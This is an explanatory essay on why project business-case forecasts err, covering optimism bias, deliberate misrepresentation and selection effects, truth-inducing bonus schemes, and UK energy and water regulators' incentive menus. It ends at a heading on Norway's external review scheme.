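# Accountability for business-case forecasts: do approval rules, audits and personal responsibility make them more accurate?

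## What is a business-case forecast, and why do the errors run in one direction?

A business case is the document that asks for approval of a project, such as a railway, dam, hospital or software system. It contains forecasts of what the project will cost, how long it will take and what benefits it will bring, and a government or company relies on those forecasts when it decides whether to spend the money. The sponsor is the person or body that proposes the project and wants it approved, and the approver is the one that decides whether to fund it.

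Researchers who compare finished projects with their business cases usually find that costs exceeded the forecast and, for some kinds of project, that benefits fell well short of it. Governments have responded with sponsorship rules, which set out what a sponsor must sign, have checked, pay for or answer for when proposing a project. How well these rules can work depends on what causes the errors, and researchers still disagree about the causes.

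### From proposal to use

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), written for the UK Department for Transport, describes the procedure for a project such as a tram line in an English city in the early 2000s. Bent Flyvbjerg is a Danish planning researcher, and much of the evidence on project forecasts comes from datasets that he and his co-authors assembled.

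The city's transport authority proposed the line, and consultants appraised it. The same consultancy typically worked on a project through all its main stages, so it could expect further work if the line went ahead. The authority sent the business case to the Department, where it competed with schemes from other cities. Officials advised and the transport minister decided, jointly with the Treasury if the cost exceeded £40 million. National taxpayers generally paid the full cost, although new light rail schemes had just begun to need a local contribution of up to 25 percent. No major scheme that had passed the business-case stage had yet lost its funding over cost.

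The final cost emerged years later, during construction, and passenger numbers later still. The UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, observed in *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) that decision-makers have often changed roles by the time problems appear. The officials responsible for major defence projects typically moved every two to three years. A forecaster may therefore never learn how accurate the forecast was.

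Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and wants something different. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a chain of these relationships in a city tunnel project. Taxpayers rely on the state government, which relies on the local government proposing the tunnel, which relies on analysts who hope to be hired again.

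Companies have similar arrangements. In *The Business Case Is Not a Forecast. It Is a Bid*, an opinion article, Nieto-Rodriguez (2026), a consultant who writes on project management, recalls a European insurer's plan to replace its main software for €310 million, with benefits of €47 million a year from the third year. The investment committee discussed the plan for about forty minutes, spent four of them on the benefits, and approved it. Afterwards, the finance director could not name anyone who would answer for the benefits. This is one person's recollection, but the same gap in accountability is easy to see in the tram line.

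### Bias and accuracy

Forecast bias is the average error in a set of forecasts, including whether they tend to be too high or too low. Forecast accuracy is how close the forecasts come to the results, regardless of the direction of the error. A set of forecasts can have no bias and still be nearly useless, because large overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in the average.

Suppose a sponsor forecasts a cost of £100 million for each of five projects, and the projects turn out to cost between £60 million and £140 million. The third column below shows the errors (actual cost minus forecast) in millions of pounds. The last column shows what the errors would have been if the sponsor had forecast £140 million each time.

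| Project | Actual cost | Error, forecast of 100 | Error, forecast of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −40 | −80 |
| B | 80 | −20 | −60 |
| C | 100 | 0 | −40 |
| D | 120 | +20 | −20 |
| E | 140 | +40 | 0 |
| Average error (bias) | | 0 | −40 |
| Average size of error | | 24 | 40 |
| Projects over budget | | 2 | 0 |

When every forecast is £100 million, the errors cancel out, so bias is zero, but the typical forecast still misses by £24 million. Raising the forecasts to £140 million eliminates overruns but increases the typical miss to £40 million. A finance ministry that counted only overruns would record the second set as a success. Any rule that punishes overruns encourages padding, which means deliberately making a forecast cautious so that the sponsor can easily meet the target.

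Road traffic forecasts come close to the first pattern. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013; first published in 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic in the opening year of 183 road projects. Actual traffic was on average 9.5 percent higher than forecast, a modest bias in the cautious direction. But half of the forecasts missed by more than 20 percent, and a quarter by more than 40 percent.

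### How large the errors are

Most writers quote cost figures from Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2002), *Cost Underestimation in Public Works Projects*. They collected data on 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion, and compared the construction cost at completion with the estimate at the decision to build, in constant prices. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects. The average overrun was 28 percent, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 39 percentage points. Rail projects overran by 45 percent on average, bridges and tunnels by 34 percent and roads by 20 percent. They found no sign that overruns had shrunk over seventy years.

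*Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) gives averages from a much larger collection of 2,062 projects, with cost figures for 1,603 of them and benefit figures for 786.

| Type of project | Average cost against forecast | Average benefits against forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | +96% | −11% |
| Rail | +40% | −34% |
| Tunnels | +36% | −19% |
| Power plants | +36% | −6% |
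| Buildings | +36% | −1% |
| Bridges | +32% | −4% |
| Roads | +24% | −4% |

Costs exceed forecasts in every row, but benefits fall short by more than a tenth only for rail, tunnels and dams. For power plants, buildings and bridges, the benefit shortfall is too small to distinguish from chance.

The rail benefit figure depends on which projects are included. In the earlier traffic study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported passenger numbers 51 percent below forecast, a figure later writers have often repeated. It excludes two German projects that the researchers treated as outliers. With those two included, the shortfall is 39.5 percent, and the larger 2021 collection gives 34 percent. None of these samples is random. For the traffic study, the researchers knew of 485 projects and rejected 275 because the data were unclear, insufficient or not comparable.

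Critics, including the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, dispute both the size of the reported overruns and the baseline from which they are measured. A sponsor estimates a project's cost for the decision to build, again when contractors bid, and again when they sign. Each estimate rests on a more detailed design than the one before, so measuring from a later one generally gives a smaller overrun. Critics of the early baseline say it is unfair to judge forecasters by their roughest figure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the approver had only that figure to go on. That reply is right for a question about business cases, but the contract price is a better baseline for judging how well engineers managed the construction.

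Changes of scope are harder to settle. The Blue Line, a light rail project in Los Angeles, gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences at substantial cost. On one view, the finished line was a different project from the original one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that sponsors routinely leave out foreseeable items to keep the first figure low. Both things happen, and the percentage overrun doesn't show which, so somebody has to judge for each project whether the sponsor could have foreseen the additions.

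The size of an overrun can depend heavily on the baseline, and the Sydney Opera House is an extreme case. It cost 102 million Australian dollars against a published budget of seven million, an overrun of about 1,400 percent. The architect's son told Flyvbjerg and colleagues that politicians had published about an eighth of the real budget, and that the overrun was about 100 percent against the real one. Published overrun figures vary even for the Channel Tunnel, whose promoters told investors in 1987 that a 10 percent allowance for unforeseen construction costs would be reasonable. In *Survival of the Un-fittest*, an article from 2009, Flyvbjerg (2013) puts the overrun at 80 percent for construction and 140 percent for financing; in two joint papers, he and his colleagues say that costs doubled.

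The measured error also depends on whether the estimate includes contingency, the reserve that a budget holds for unforeseen costs. In a note on rail projects, the UK Department for Transport explained that its measure of optimism bias leaves contingency out of the estimate, so a figure of 20 percent does not mean that the budget was 20 percent too low. With contingencies and the Department's standard additions included, costs grew by only 7 percent on average from one stage of the rail investment process to the next. The Department called such estimates "reasonably accurate", but the 7 percent average describes bias, and the spread around it could still be wide. Newer research for the Department adds more than 6,500 projects and measures from several approval points, which should make it easier to see how the choice of baseline affects the results.

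The cost bias remains despite all this, but the size of the average overrun depends on the point from which it is measured and whether the estimate included a reserve. Readers need to know both to interpret any reported average.

### Optimism, misrepresentation and selection

Optimism bias means that forecasters sincerely believe forecasts that are too favourable on average. Psychologists have found it in many experiments. In one that Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount, students took an average of 55 days to finish their honours theses, 22 more than they had predicted. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who did most to develop the idea, described the bias in a team he belonged to, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members privately guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. One of them, an expert in the field, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams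 had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and needed eight more years. Its members had no approver to deceive, but they had planned from the details of their own project and ignored the record of others.

Strategic misrepresentation means that sponsors deliberately skew forecasts in a project's favour to win approval. A consultant told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why cost estimates always came out low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Some forecasters say that low estimates serve the public because contractors would spend all of a higher budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject that defence because a project with a falsely low cost estimate can displace a better one whose sponsor gave an honest figure.

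Selection can make the forecasts for approved projects too optimistic even when no forecaster is deluded or deceitful. Suppose an approver compares three projects of equal value. Honest and competent forecasters estimate each one, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The approver picks the project with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most optimistic error because the projects are equal. The expected value of the largest of three such errors is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so the chosen project will on average fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations, although no forecaster was biased. The average shortfall is 0.56 with two candidates and 1.54 with ten.

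James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It weakens when one project is truly better than the others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the approver picks the best project 73 percent of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.) At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. Selection therefore causes the most disappointment when the candidates are close in value and the forecasts are noisy, as they are in many competitions for public money. The same effect can occur when a single project has to clear a fixed hurdle, since some projects clear it only because their estimates were too high.

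A rough calculation suggests that the effect of selection could be large enough to matter. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found a spread of 39 percentage points in transport cost errors. If those errors were honest and approvers always picked the cheapest of three equal proposals, the winner would overrun by about 33 percent, more than the 28 percent they observed. This does not show that selection caused the overruns, because real approvers do not choose on cost alone and the 39 points describe projects that had already won approval. But it does undercut the common argument, made by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, that errors caused merely by incomplete information would fall about equally on both sides of zero. That holds across all proposals, but not among the ones an approver picked because they looked good.

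The three causes can reinforce one another. Flyvbjerg uses "survival of the un-fittest" to describe a competition in which the projects that look best on paper are those with the most exaggerated forecasts. An approver who ranks proposals by their promised results will favour sponsors who are deluded, dishonest or lucky, and it is hard to tell which from the business case alone.

### The evidence on motive

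Much of the case for deliberate deception rests on the long record of overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that if forecasters were merely optimistic, the profession would have noticed and corrected its errors over seventy years. Since it did not, they conclude that the low estimates must have benefited forecasters. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo replied in 2003 that we should not take such learning for granted, even among experts. The tram line example gives some support to their view, because people who move to another post before the results arrive have little to learn from. Selection also weakens the argument, because approved projects will keep disappointing even if forecasters' errors are honest and balanced and they have nothing to correct.

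Direct testimony is better evidence. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US public transport projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that many told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost forecast and raised its passenger forecast to please a local politician. Wachs studied only a few cases and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

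The British interviews behind the 2004 guidance are more mixed. One planner told Flyvbjerg's team, "You know that the budget is too low", and explained that councillors did not want to hear it because high costs reduced the chance of national funding. A project manager said that sponsors certainly set out to make projects look good, but then added, "I don't think it is very deliberate". Most interviewees blamed routine more than intent to cheat. Local authorities stressed benefits because everyone did, and nobody had asked for a careful study of the risks. Yet almost all the interviewees confirmed that some sponsors had used the system deliberately.

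Some also said that an authority that gave a realistic cost for its tram line risked losing to one that did not, so even planners who disliked understating costs did it. This makes it harder to distinguish lying from custom. A planner who knows that a figure is low, knows that every rival's figure is low too, and assumes that the ministry also knows is not quite deceiving anyone, but the forecast is just as inaccurate.

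The third body of evidence is a tally by Flyvbjerg and colleagues of the stated reasons for wrong traffic forecasts in 26 rail and 208 road projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common reason for rail. It was not among the main reasons for road, where the leading ones were technical, such as outdated traffic counts and land-use plans that were never carried out. The rail forecasts were also heavily inflated, unlike the road forecasts. The researchers concluded that the rail errors pointed to intent.

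The tally does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers collected first-hand statements for only 16 of the 234 projects. For the other 218 they relied on earlier studies, and the records do not show whether a project manager or a researcher stated the cause. A cause recorded as "slanted" may therefore be a researcher's diagnosis rather than a manager's admission. One of those earlier studies was by Wachs, so the tally is not fully independent of his interviews. The researchers also cite the British interviews as evidence of intent, but the guidance document itself says it would be unfair to accuse most authorities of calculated under-budgeting.

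Selection may also explain the contrast between rail and road. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that most US highway money reaches the states by formula, whereas rail projects compete for discretionary grants. Competition gives sponsors a motive to exaggerate, but it also strengthens selection by giving approvers more candidates to choose among. Either effect would make rail forecasts look worse than road forecasts.

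The testimony shows that some sponsors and planners, in at least two countries, knowingly put forward figures that were too favourable, but not how much of the average error they caused. Flyvbjerg and colleagues wrote in 2002 that they had not provided final proof that lying was the main cause, but their abstract refers plainly to lying without conveying that caution. After long discussions with Kahneman, Flyvbjerg concluded that optimism dominates where stakes and political pressure are low, and that misrepresentation becomes more important as they rise. That is plausible, but the argument was only about these two explanations and left out selection.

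### Why the cause matters for the choice of rule

A penalty for false forecasts can deter a sponsor who knows the forecast is false, but a sincere optimist expects to be proved right and so has little reason to fear the penalty. Information would help the optimist, above all the results of similar finished projects. Reference class forecasting is based on this idea.

A penalty can do harm when the error comes from selection. In the example of the three honest forecasters, the approver picks the highest estimate, the project disappoints, and the sponsor is fined despite having done nothing wrong. Sponsors who expect this will pad their next forecasts, which will reduce overruns without making the forecasts more accurate.

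The approver can correct for selection by marking the winning estimate down towards the average for comparable projects, and by more when the forecasts are noisier. If true values vary as much across projects as the errors do, the right adjustment halves the distance between the estimate and that average. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on the same problem in randomised experiments, adds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to choose the best option or to value the chosen one accurately. An approver who needs both a sound choice and a reliable budget has to do both, and cannot do either by threatening the sponsor.

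## What would a rule have to do to make honesty pay?

A threat deters a dishonest sponsor only if the sponsor expects to lose more by exaggerating than it gains. Let V be what approval is worth to the sponsor, P the penalty for a false forecast, and q the chance that the sponsor will bear that penalty. The sponsor expects to gain by exaggerating whenever V is greater than q × P.

Suppose approval is worth 100 to the sponsor and the penalty is 200. The expected penalty equals the value of approval when q is one half, so the sponsor must face at least an even chance of being penalized. If the chance is only 30 percent, the expected penalty is 60, and exaggeration leaves the sponsor 40 better off on average. Without better detection, the approver would have to raise the penalty above 333 to deter this sponsor.

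A dishonest sponsor faces the penalty only if four things happen: the project finishes, somebody compares the results with the forecast, the approver shows that the sponsor was dishonest and not merely unlucky, and the penalty reaches people who may have changed jobs by then. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the overall chance is 41 percent. This is less than even, so a penalty of 200 is too small.

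The condition assumes that an exaggerated forecast always wins approval and an honest one never does. Suppose instead that the honest forecast has a 40 percent chance and the exaggerated one 80 percent. Exaggerating then adds 40 to the sponsor's expected gain. The sponsor risks the penalty only if the project is approved, so at a 30 percent chance of punishment the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.3 × 200, or 48, and the sponsor does better to be honest. If the honest forecast's chance drops to 20 percent, the gain from exaggerating rises to 60, which exceeds the expected penalty. A given penalty therefore deters sponsors of strong projects more easily than sponsors of weak ones.

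Honest sponsors also miss their forecasts. Suppose an approver fines every miss, and honest forecasts miss 20 percent of the time while exaggerated ones miss 50 percent of the time. Exaggerating then raises the chance of a fine by only 30 percentage points. A fine of 334 would be just enough to outweigh an approval worth 100, but honest sponsors would pay an average of 67 each. They could avoid much of that by padding their forecasts.

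The condition describes a sponsor who cares only about the payoff, and some sponsors will be honest even when they would gain by lying. Economists long assumed that people lie whenever the gain outweighs the risk of punishment, but Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) call this too pessimistic. They point out that in most studies of tax compliance, people pay more than would be expected from audit and penalty rates alone.

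### A bonus for the best estimate

An approver can also try to make the honest forecast the most profitable one, without proving that anybody lied. Martin Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* analysed such a scheme in 1976. Soviet factory managers had earned bonuses for beating their output targets, so they told planners that they could produce very little. A reform that began in 1971 let enterprises choose their own targets and tied the bonus to both the target and the result.

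For a forecast f and a result x, the bonus is:

- B + bf + a(x − f) if the result reaches the forecast
- B + bf − c(f − x) if the result falls short

The manager receives a fixed sum B, plus b for each unit promised and a for each unit above the promise, minus c for each unit below it. The scheme works only if a is smaller than b and b is smaller than c.

If a = 0.1, b = 0.25, c = 0.4 and B = 0, a manager who knows that the factory will produce exactly 100 does best with an honest forecast of 100, which earns 25. A forecast of 80 earns 20 for the forecast itself and 2 for the extra output, or 22 in all. A forecast of 120 earns 30 but loses 8 for the shortfall, which also leaves 22.

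When the result is uncertain, consider what happens if the manager raises the forecast by one unit. If the result still reaches the forecast, the manager gains b and gives up a. If it falls short, the manager gains b and loses c. Write F for the probability of falling short. The manager should keep raising the forecast until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − F)(b − a) = F(c − b), so F = (b − a)/(c − a)

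The best forecast is therefore a quantile of the manager's own beliefs, the level the manager thinks the result will fall below with probability F. With the coefficients above, F is 0.15/0.30, or one half, so the manager reports the median. The Soviet rules required c to be at least 30 percent above b, and a to be at least 30 percent below b. An enterprise with coefficients exactly at those limits would also have reported its median.

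Statisticians call a payment formula a proper scoring rule if forecasters can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Weitzman's version is useful for budgets because the approver can choose which quantile to ask for. He suggested using it for cost-plus contracts, with x as the negative of the cost, and gave the example of a firm building a pilot nuclear reactor for the US government.

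Approvers often want a P50 or P85 estimate, the cost a project has a 50 or 85 percent chance of staying within. If a is 0.1 and c is 0.4, setting b to 0.25 gives a contractor reason to report its P50, and lowering b to 0.145 gives it reason to report its P85. A simple fine for overruns also produces cautious estimates, but the approver cannot tell how cautious they are.

A risk-averse manager chooses a safer target than the formula implies, so planners who do not know how risk-averse the manager is cannot tell exactly which quantile the target represents. The scheme also leaves managers some reason to hold output back, an older problem that arises when planners base next period's targets on this period's output. Weitzman thought the reform had made this problem less serious by fixing the coefficients for five years. He called the scheme "a clever innovation" but noted sporadic reports of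 enterprises struggling to understand or apply it.

### When approval depends on the forecast

Weitzman's result depends on the manager running the factory whatever target he or she chooses. It does not hold for a project sponsor, who may get nothing if the forecast is too modest.

Suppose a project will deliver benefits of 100, the approver funds only projects with a forecast of at least 120, and approval is worth 100 to the sponsor apart from any bonus. If the sponsor honestly forecasts 100, the approver rejects the project and the sponsor gets nothing. If the sponsor forecasts 120, the sponsor gets the approval and a bonus of 22. The formula's penalty for exaggerating by 20 is only 3, far less than the 100 that approval is worth.

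To outweigh the prize, c would have to rise from 0.4 to 6.5. At that level, a sponsor already sure of approval would do best to submit a forecast that the project has about a 98 percent chance of beating, so raising c enough to deter exaggeration would also encourage extreme padding.

Charging for approval works better in theory. Suppose the sponsor must pay a fixed 130 when its project wins (a B of −130 in the formula). A sponsor whose project will deliver 100 then loses 8 by claiming 120, so it has no reason to exaggerate. A sponsor whose project delivers 120 breaks even, and one whose project delivers 140 gains 5. The charge doesn't change the coefficients or the incentive to report the median. But the approver must know what approval is worth to the sponsor. If it is worth 150 rather than 100, the sponsor who exaggerates gains 42. The sponsor must also be able to pay, which is a problem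 for any scheme that makes sponsors share project costs.

Even if every sponsor reports an honest median, the projects an approver picks for their high forecasts will still fall short of those forecasts on average, because picking high forecasts favors overestimates.

### When the forecaster can influence the result

The derivation also assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the result. Weitzman relaxed this assumption by letting the manager raise output through extra effort. A manager who would accept less than c for the effort of producing one more unit will work to make up any shortfall. This extra work makes the forecast more reliable, which was welcome in a planned economy because other factories depended on the promised deliveries.

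Project sponsors can make a forecast come true in less welcome ways, by cutting the scope, moving costs to another budget or, if the budget was generous, spending all of it. The positive coefficient a gives them some reason to keep saving once they are below budget. If the approver paid only for closeness to the forecast, a sponsor who found a cheaper way to build would lose money by using it.

The sponsor may also measure the result, as is common with benefits. *Honest Lies* tested this situation with dice. Participants earned money for their predictions under a scoring rule and then reported the rolls themselves, so they could earn more by skewing a prediction and reporting a roll to match. They clearly lied about the rolls but hardly skewed their predictions. About 95 percent gave up some money to look honest, while only 44 percent showed a preference for being honest for its own sake.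 Once they looked honest, participants cheated as much as they could. An approver who relied on a sponsor's own figures could therefore receive a sensible-looking forecast and later a false report of success.

### Honesty without a reward

In a typical budgeting experiment, one participant plays a manager who knows what a project will cost and reports a figure to a firm that does not know. The firm funds the reported figure, and the manager keeps the slack, which is the accounting term for the difference between the reported and actual cost. A manager who cares only about money should report the highest cost the firm will accept.

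Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001), in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, found that many participants reported honestly even though lying would have earned them more money. In later experiments, participants have often claimed some slack, but less than they could have. This matches the tax evidence and suggests that an approver who trusts sponsors will not always receive the worst possible forecast.

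This honesty can weaken when a lie also benefits colleagues. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) ran two experiments in which other employees, who made no report themselves, shared in the slack. They expected sharing to make a lie easier to justify, and in the first experiment managers did report less honestly when the slack was shared. A transport authority competing for a national grant is in a similar position, since the money would benefit a whole city.

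The experiment in *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It* varied incentive pay, the honesty of a participant's peers and the effectiveness of the audit. Stronger incentive pay made reports less truthful. Honest peers made them more truthful, though less so when incentive pay was strong. The effectiveness of the audit had no significant effect, which fits poorly with the deterrence condition, in which a better audit raises q. One null result can't settle whether better audits deter misreporting, and a laboratory can't reproduce the stakes of a large public project. But the peer effect is consistent with the behavior of the British planners who understated costs because they believed their rivals did.

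### Ofgem's menu

Two British regulators have used truth-inducing contracts on a large scale. Ofgem regulates the regional monopolies that run the energy networks, and Ofwat regulates water companies in England and Wales. Each regulator decides how much a company needs to spend over several years and limits customers' bills accordingly. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the saving, so it gains by overstating its costs, whereas the sponsor of a tram line is tempted to understate them.

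Ofgem tried to counter this with a menu called the Information Quality Incentive. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which heard an appeal about the version for local electricity networks, set out how it worked in the CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited*. Ofgem made its own estimate of each company's efficient costs and compared the company's forecast with it. The comparison determined three things:

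- **The allowance.** Ofgem gave its own estimate a weight of 75 percent and the company's forecast 25 percent.
- **The sharing rate.** A company with a lower forecast kept a larger share of any saving and bore a larger share of any overspend.
- **An upfront payment or charge.** A company with a lower forecast received more.

Suppose Ofgem's estimate is 100 and the company forecasts 120. Its allowance is 105, its sharing rate is 50 percent and it pays an upfront charge of 1.8. If it then spends 100, it keeps half of the 5 it saves and ends up 0.7 ahead. Had it forecast 100, it would have had no saving to share but would have received an upfront payment of 1.7.

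The table shows the company's total gain or loss, with all figures as percentages of Ofgem's estimate.

| Actual spending | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 | −9.6 |

In each row, the company earns the most when its forecast matches what it spends. Earnings also rise as you move up a column, so the company gains by spending less, whatever it forecast. The upfront payment is what makes an accurate forecast the most profitable one. Without it, a company that expected to spend 100 would have earned 3.4 by forecasting 130 and nothing by forecasting 100.

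However, the reward for accuracy is small. A company that expects to spend 100 and forecasts 110 loses only 0.2. For a company with efficient costs of £1 billion, padding the forecast by £100 million costs £2 million, while cutting actual spending by the same amount is worth about £60 million.

The company could also hope to raise Ofgem's estimate, which started from a comparison of the companies' submissions. If padding its forecast by 10 points raised that estimate by even half a point, the company would recover what it lost on the menu. The problem with approval arises here in a milder form, because the forecast affects something the forecaster cares about more than the bonus.

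### What the companies forecast

Ofgem used the menu in price controls between 2005 and 2021. Part-way through those that began in 2013 and 2015, it compared the companies' forecasts with what they by then expected to spend. According to Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), the forecasts were between 1 and 23 percent too high, depending on the sector and on whether Ofgem had accepted the plan early. In an example based on the gas distribution menu, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million earned only £0.3 million less than if its forecast had been accurate.

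These gaps do not measure padding directly. Some of the spending figures were still forecasts, and a company can beat an honest forecast by becoming more efficient, which the menu also rewarded. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018) concluded that the companies' high returns came partly from real efficiency improvements. Ofgem also had no comparable group of companies without a menu, so nobody can say how high the forecasts would have been otherwise. One company told Ofgem that the menu had produced better outcomes than no incentive at all.

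The electricity networks give one sign that forecasts could change. Ofgem accepted the plans of four of the 14 local networks early, with an upfront reward of 2.5 percent of their spending, and told the other ten to resubmit. Those ten asked for £743 million less in their second plans, a cut of about 4 percent. They had evidently not submitted their lowest figures the first time, although the menu was meant to reward them for a best estimate. Even after the cut, the forecasts of all five ownership groups were 4 to 13 percent above Ofgem's final view of efficient costs. UK Power Networks, which had the largest gap, blamed much of it on information that became available later and on Ofgem's own choices.

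Ofgem then changed the rewards after the companies had submitted their plans. It had lowered its cost estimates so far that none of the ten resubmitted plans would have earned an upfront payment, so it made the menu more generous, at a cost to consumers of about £290 million. British Gas, which pays the networks to deliver its electricity, appealed, arguing that the change could not improve plans that already existed and would teach companies to expect leniency. Ofgem replied that companies would stop trusting the menu if it took away rewards by changing its own estimate.

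The CMA accepted that Ofgem was entitled to make an adjustment. It noted that giving every company the same extra sum does not change which forecast pays best, but that an unexpected change can affect how much companies trust the next set of rules. It upheld part of the complaint, and its decision cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million, or less than 0.4 percent, according to *Electricity distribution*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera. A sponsor responds to the payoffs it expects, so a truth-inducing contract depends on the approver keeping to the published formula even when the results are embarrassing.

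### Ofwat's menu

Ofwat introduced menus for capital spending in its 2009 price review and extended them to operating costs in 2014. Anglian Water's *Future use of menus as part of price setting methodology* (2015) is the fullest account of how companies responded. Anglian, a regulated company, was arguing that menus should be abolished, but it published the figures behind its case.

A menu can draw out honest forecasts only if companies commit before they see the regulator's estimate. For the 2014 menu, Ofwat let companies make their final choice after it had published its decisions, when it could no longer learn anything useful from their forecasts. Companies could still choose a lower figure and keep a larger share of their savings, but they left 20 of their 26 choices unchanged. Two of the six changes were by companies that said they wanted a simpler set of figures to show their stakeholders.

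Companies were indifferent to the choice because it barely changed their payoffs. A company that left its choice at 100 and then spent 90 earned 5.0 percent of Ofwat's estimate. Choosing 90 in advance would have earned it 5.1 percent, but it would have lost more if the savings failed to appear. Anglian asked the regulation managers of all 18 companies how important the choice had been, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 12 who replied, 11 answered 1 or 2.

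The same managers rated another incentive much more highly. Ofwat had promised to grade each company's whole business plan, with rewards for the best and extra scrutiny for plans it sent back. Ten of the 12 gave this incentive a 4 or a 5, even though Ofwat had not announced detailed criteria or the size of the rewards in advance. Anglian attributed the high ratings largely to companies' concern for their reputation, and especially to their fear of having to resubmit. Its survey shows that the grading got boards' attention, but it doesn't show whether their forecasts became more accurate. Anglian also warned that companies might respond less next time because the financial rewards had turned out to be small.

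### What replaced the menus

In its 2019 price review, Ofwat switched to a formula that rewards low forecasts. According to Ofgem's 2018 workshop paper, a company that forecast 10 percent more than Ofwat's estimate would keep 40 percent of any saving and bear 60 percent of any overspend. One that forecast 10 percent less would keep 60 percent and bear 50 percent. At every level of actual spending, the company with the lower forecast does at least as well, so the formula doesn't reward accuracy. A company that expected to spend 10 percent more than Ofwat's estimate would do better by forecasting 10 percent less.

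But companies also have a reason to forecast high, because a regulator may treat a low forecast as evidence that the company needs less money and reduce its allowance. During appeals against the 2019 review, Ofwat faced the claim that its sharing rates had encouraged companies to ask for too little. It replied in *Reference of the PR19 final determinations* (2020) that there was no evidence of companies cutting their requests below an efficient level.

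For its 2024 review, Ofwat proposed to grade business plans from "outstanding" to "inadequate". Oxera's *Reflections in the water* describes rewards and penalties of up to 30 basis points of the return on regulated equity, or 0.3 percent of the shareholders' investment as the regulator measures it. Ofwat also later varied the sharing rates according to the quality of its own evidence. Its *Response to common issues on expenditure allowances* (2025) explains that the rates reflected places where its cost benchmarks were less robust.

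Ofgem had moved in that direction earlier. Its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2019) dropped the menu because companies had systematically forecast more than they spent. It replaced the menu's sharing rates with an average of two rates, 50 percent for costs that Ofgem could estimate with confidence and 15 percent for the rest. Two companies objected that this gave them the least incentive to save on uncertain costs, where management could make the most difference.

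A separate Business Plan Incentive rewarded companies that forecast costs below Ofgem's benchmark. Where Ofgem had no good benchmark, it removed poorly justified costs from the allowance and charged a penalty of 10 percent of the amount removed. Suppose a company adds £10 million of costs that it does not expect to incur. If Ofgem removes them, the company pays £1 million. If Ofgem misses them, the company keeps its share of the unspent £10 million, which is £1.5 million at a sharing rate of 15 percent and £5 million at 50 percent. On average, padding is therefore profitable unless Ofgem catches it at least 60 percent of the time at the 15 percent rate, or 83 percent of the time at the 50 percent rate.

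Ofgem did impose a large penalty under the scheme. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) lists £64.1 million for National Grid's electricity transmission business, about 1.2 percent of its allowed spending, and a reward of £21.8 million for the transmission company in the north of Scotland. Some companies asked for the old menu back in the next round. Ofgem declined, and kept the Business Plan Incentive in a revised form with three parts:

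| What Ofgem assesses | Maximum reward (basis points) | Maximum penalty (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plan is complete | none | 20 |
| Whether its costs are efficient and well justified | 40 | 20 |
| Whether it is clear, ambitious and credible | 20 | 20 |

The results, summarised by Oxera (2025), covered only a small part of that range, from a penalty of 11.8 basis points to a reward of 11.8. Six of the eight companies received a reward. Ofgem allowed 85 percent of the baseline spending that companies requested, against 84 percent in the previous round. If the revised incentive had made requests much more realistic, Ofgem should have had less to cut, unless it had also become stricter. Nobody can check the accuracy of these forecasts until the companies have spent the money.

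The revised scheme still works best where companies do similar work. When Ofgem can compare costs across companies, it calculates the reward or penalty from how far each company is from an efficient benchmark. It has no such benchmark for one-off costs, so its staff judge how well the company has justified them. Most business cases for large public projects involve one-off costs, and an approver who wants a benchmark has to get it from someone other than the sponsor.

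## Does review by outsiders before approval make forecasts more accurate?

An approver can hire people with no stake in a project to check the sponsor's forecast and make their own. Norway has required this for large state projects since 2000, and researchers have tracked its results for longer than those of any similar scheme. Overruns on large roads became much rarer after the reviews began. But adding the same percentage to every earlier estimate would have produced nearly the same figures, so the evidence that budgets became more realistic is stronger than the evidence that forecasting improved.

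### How the Norwegian scheme works

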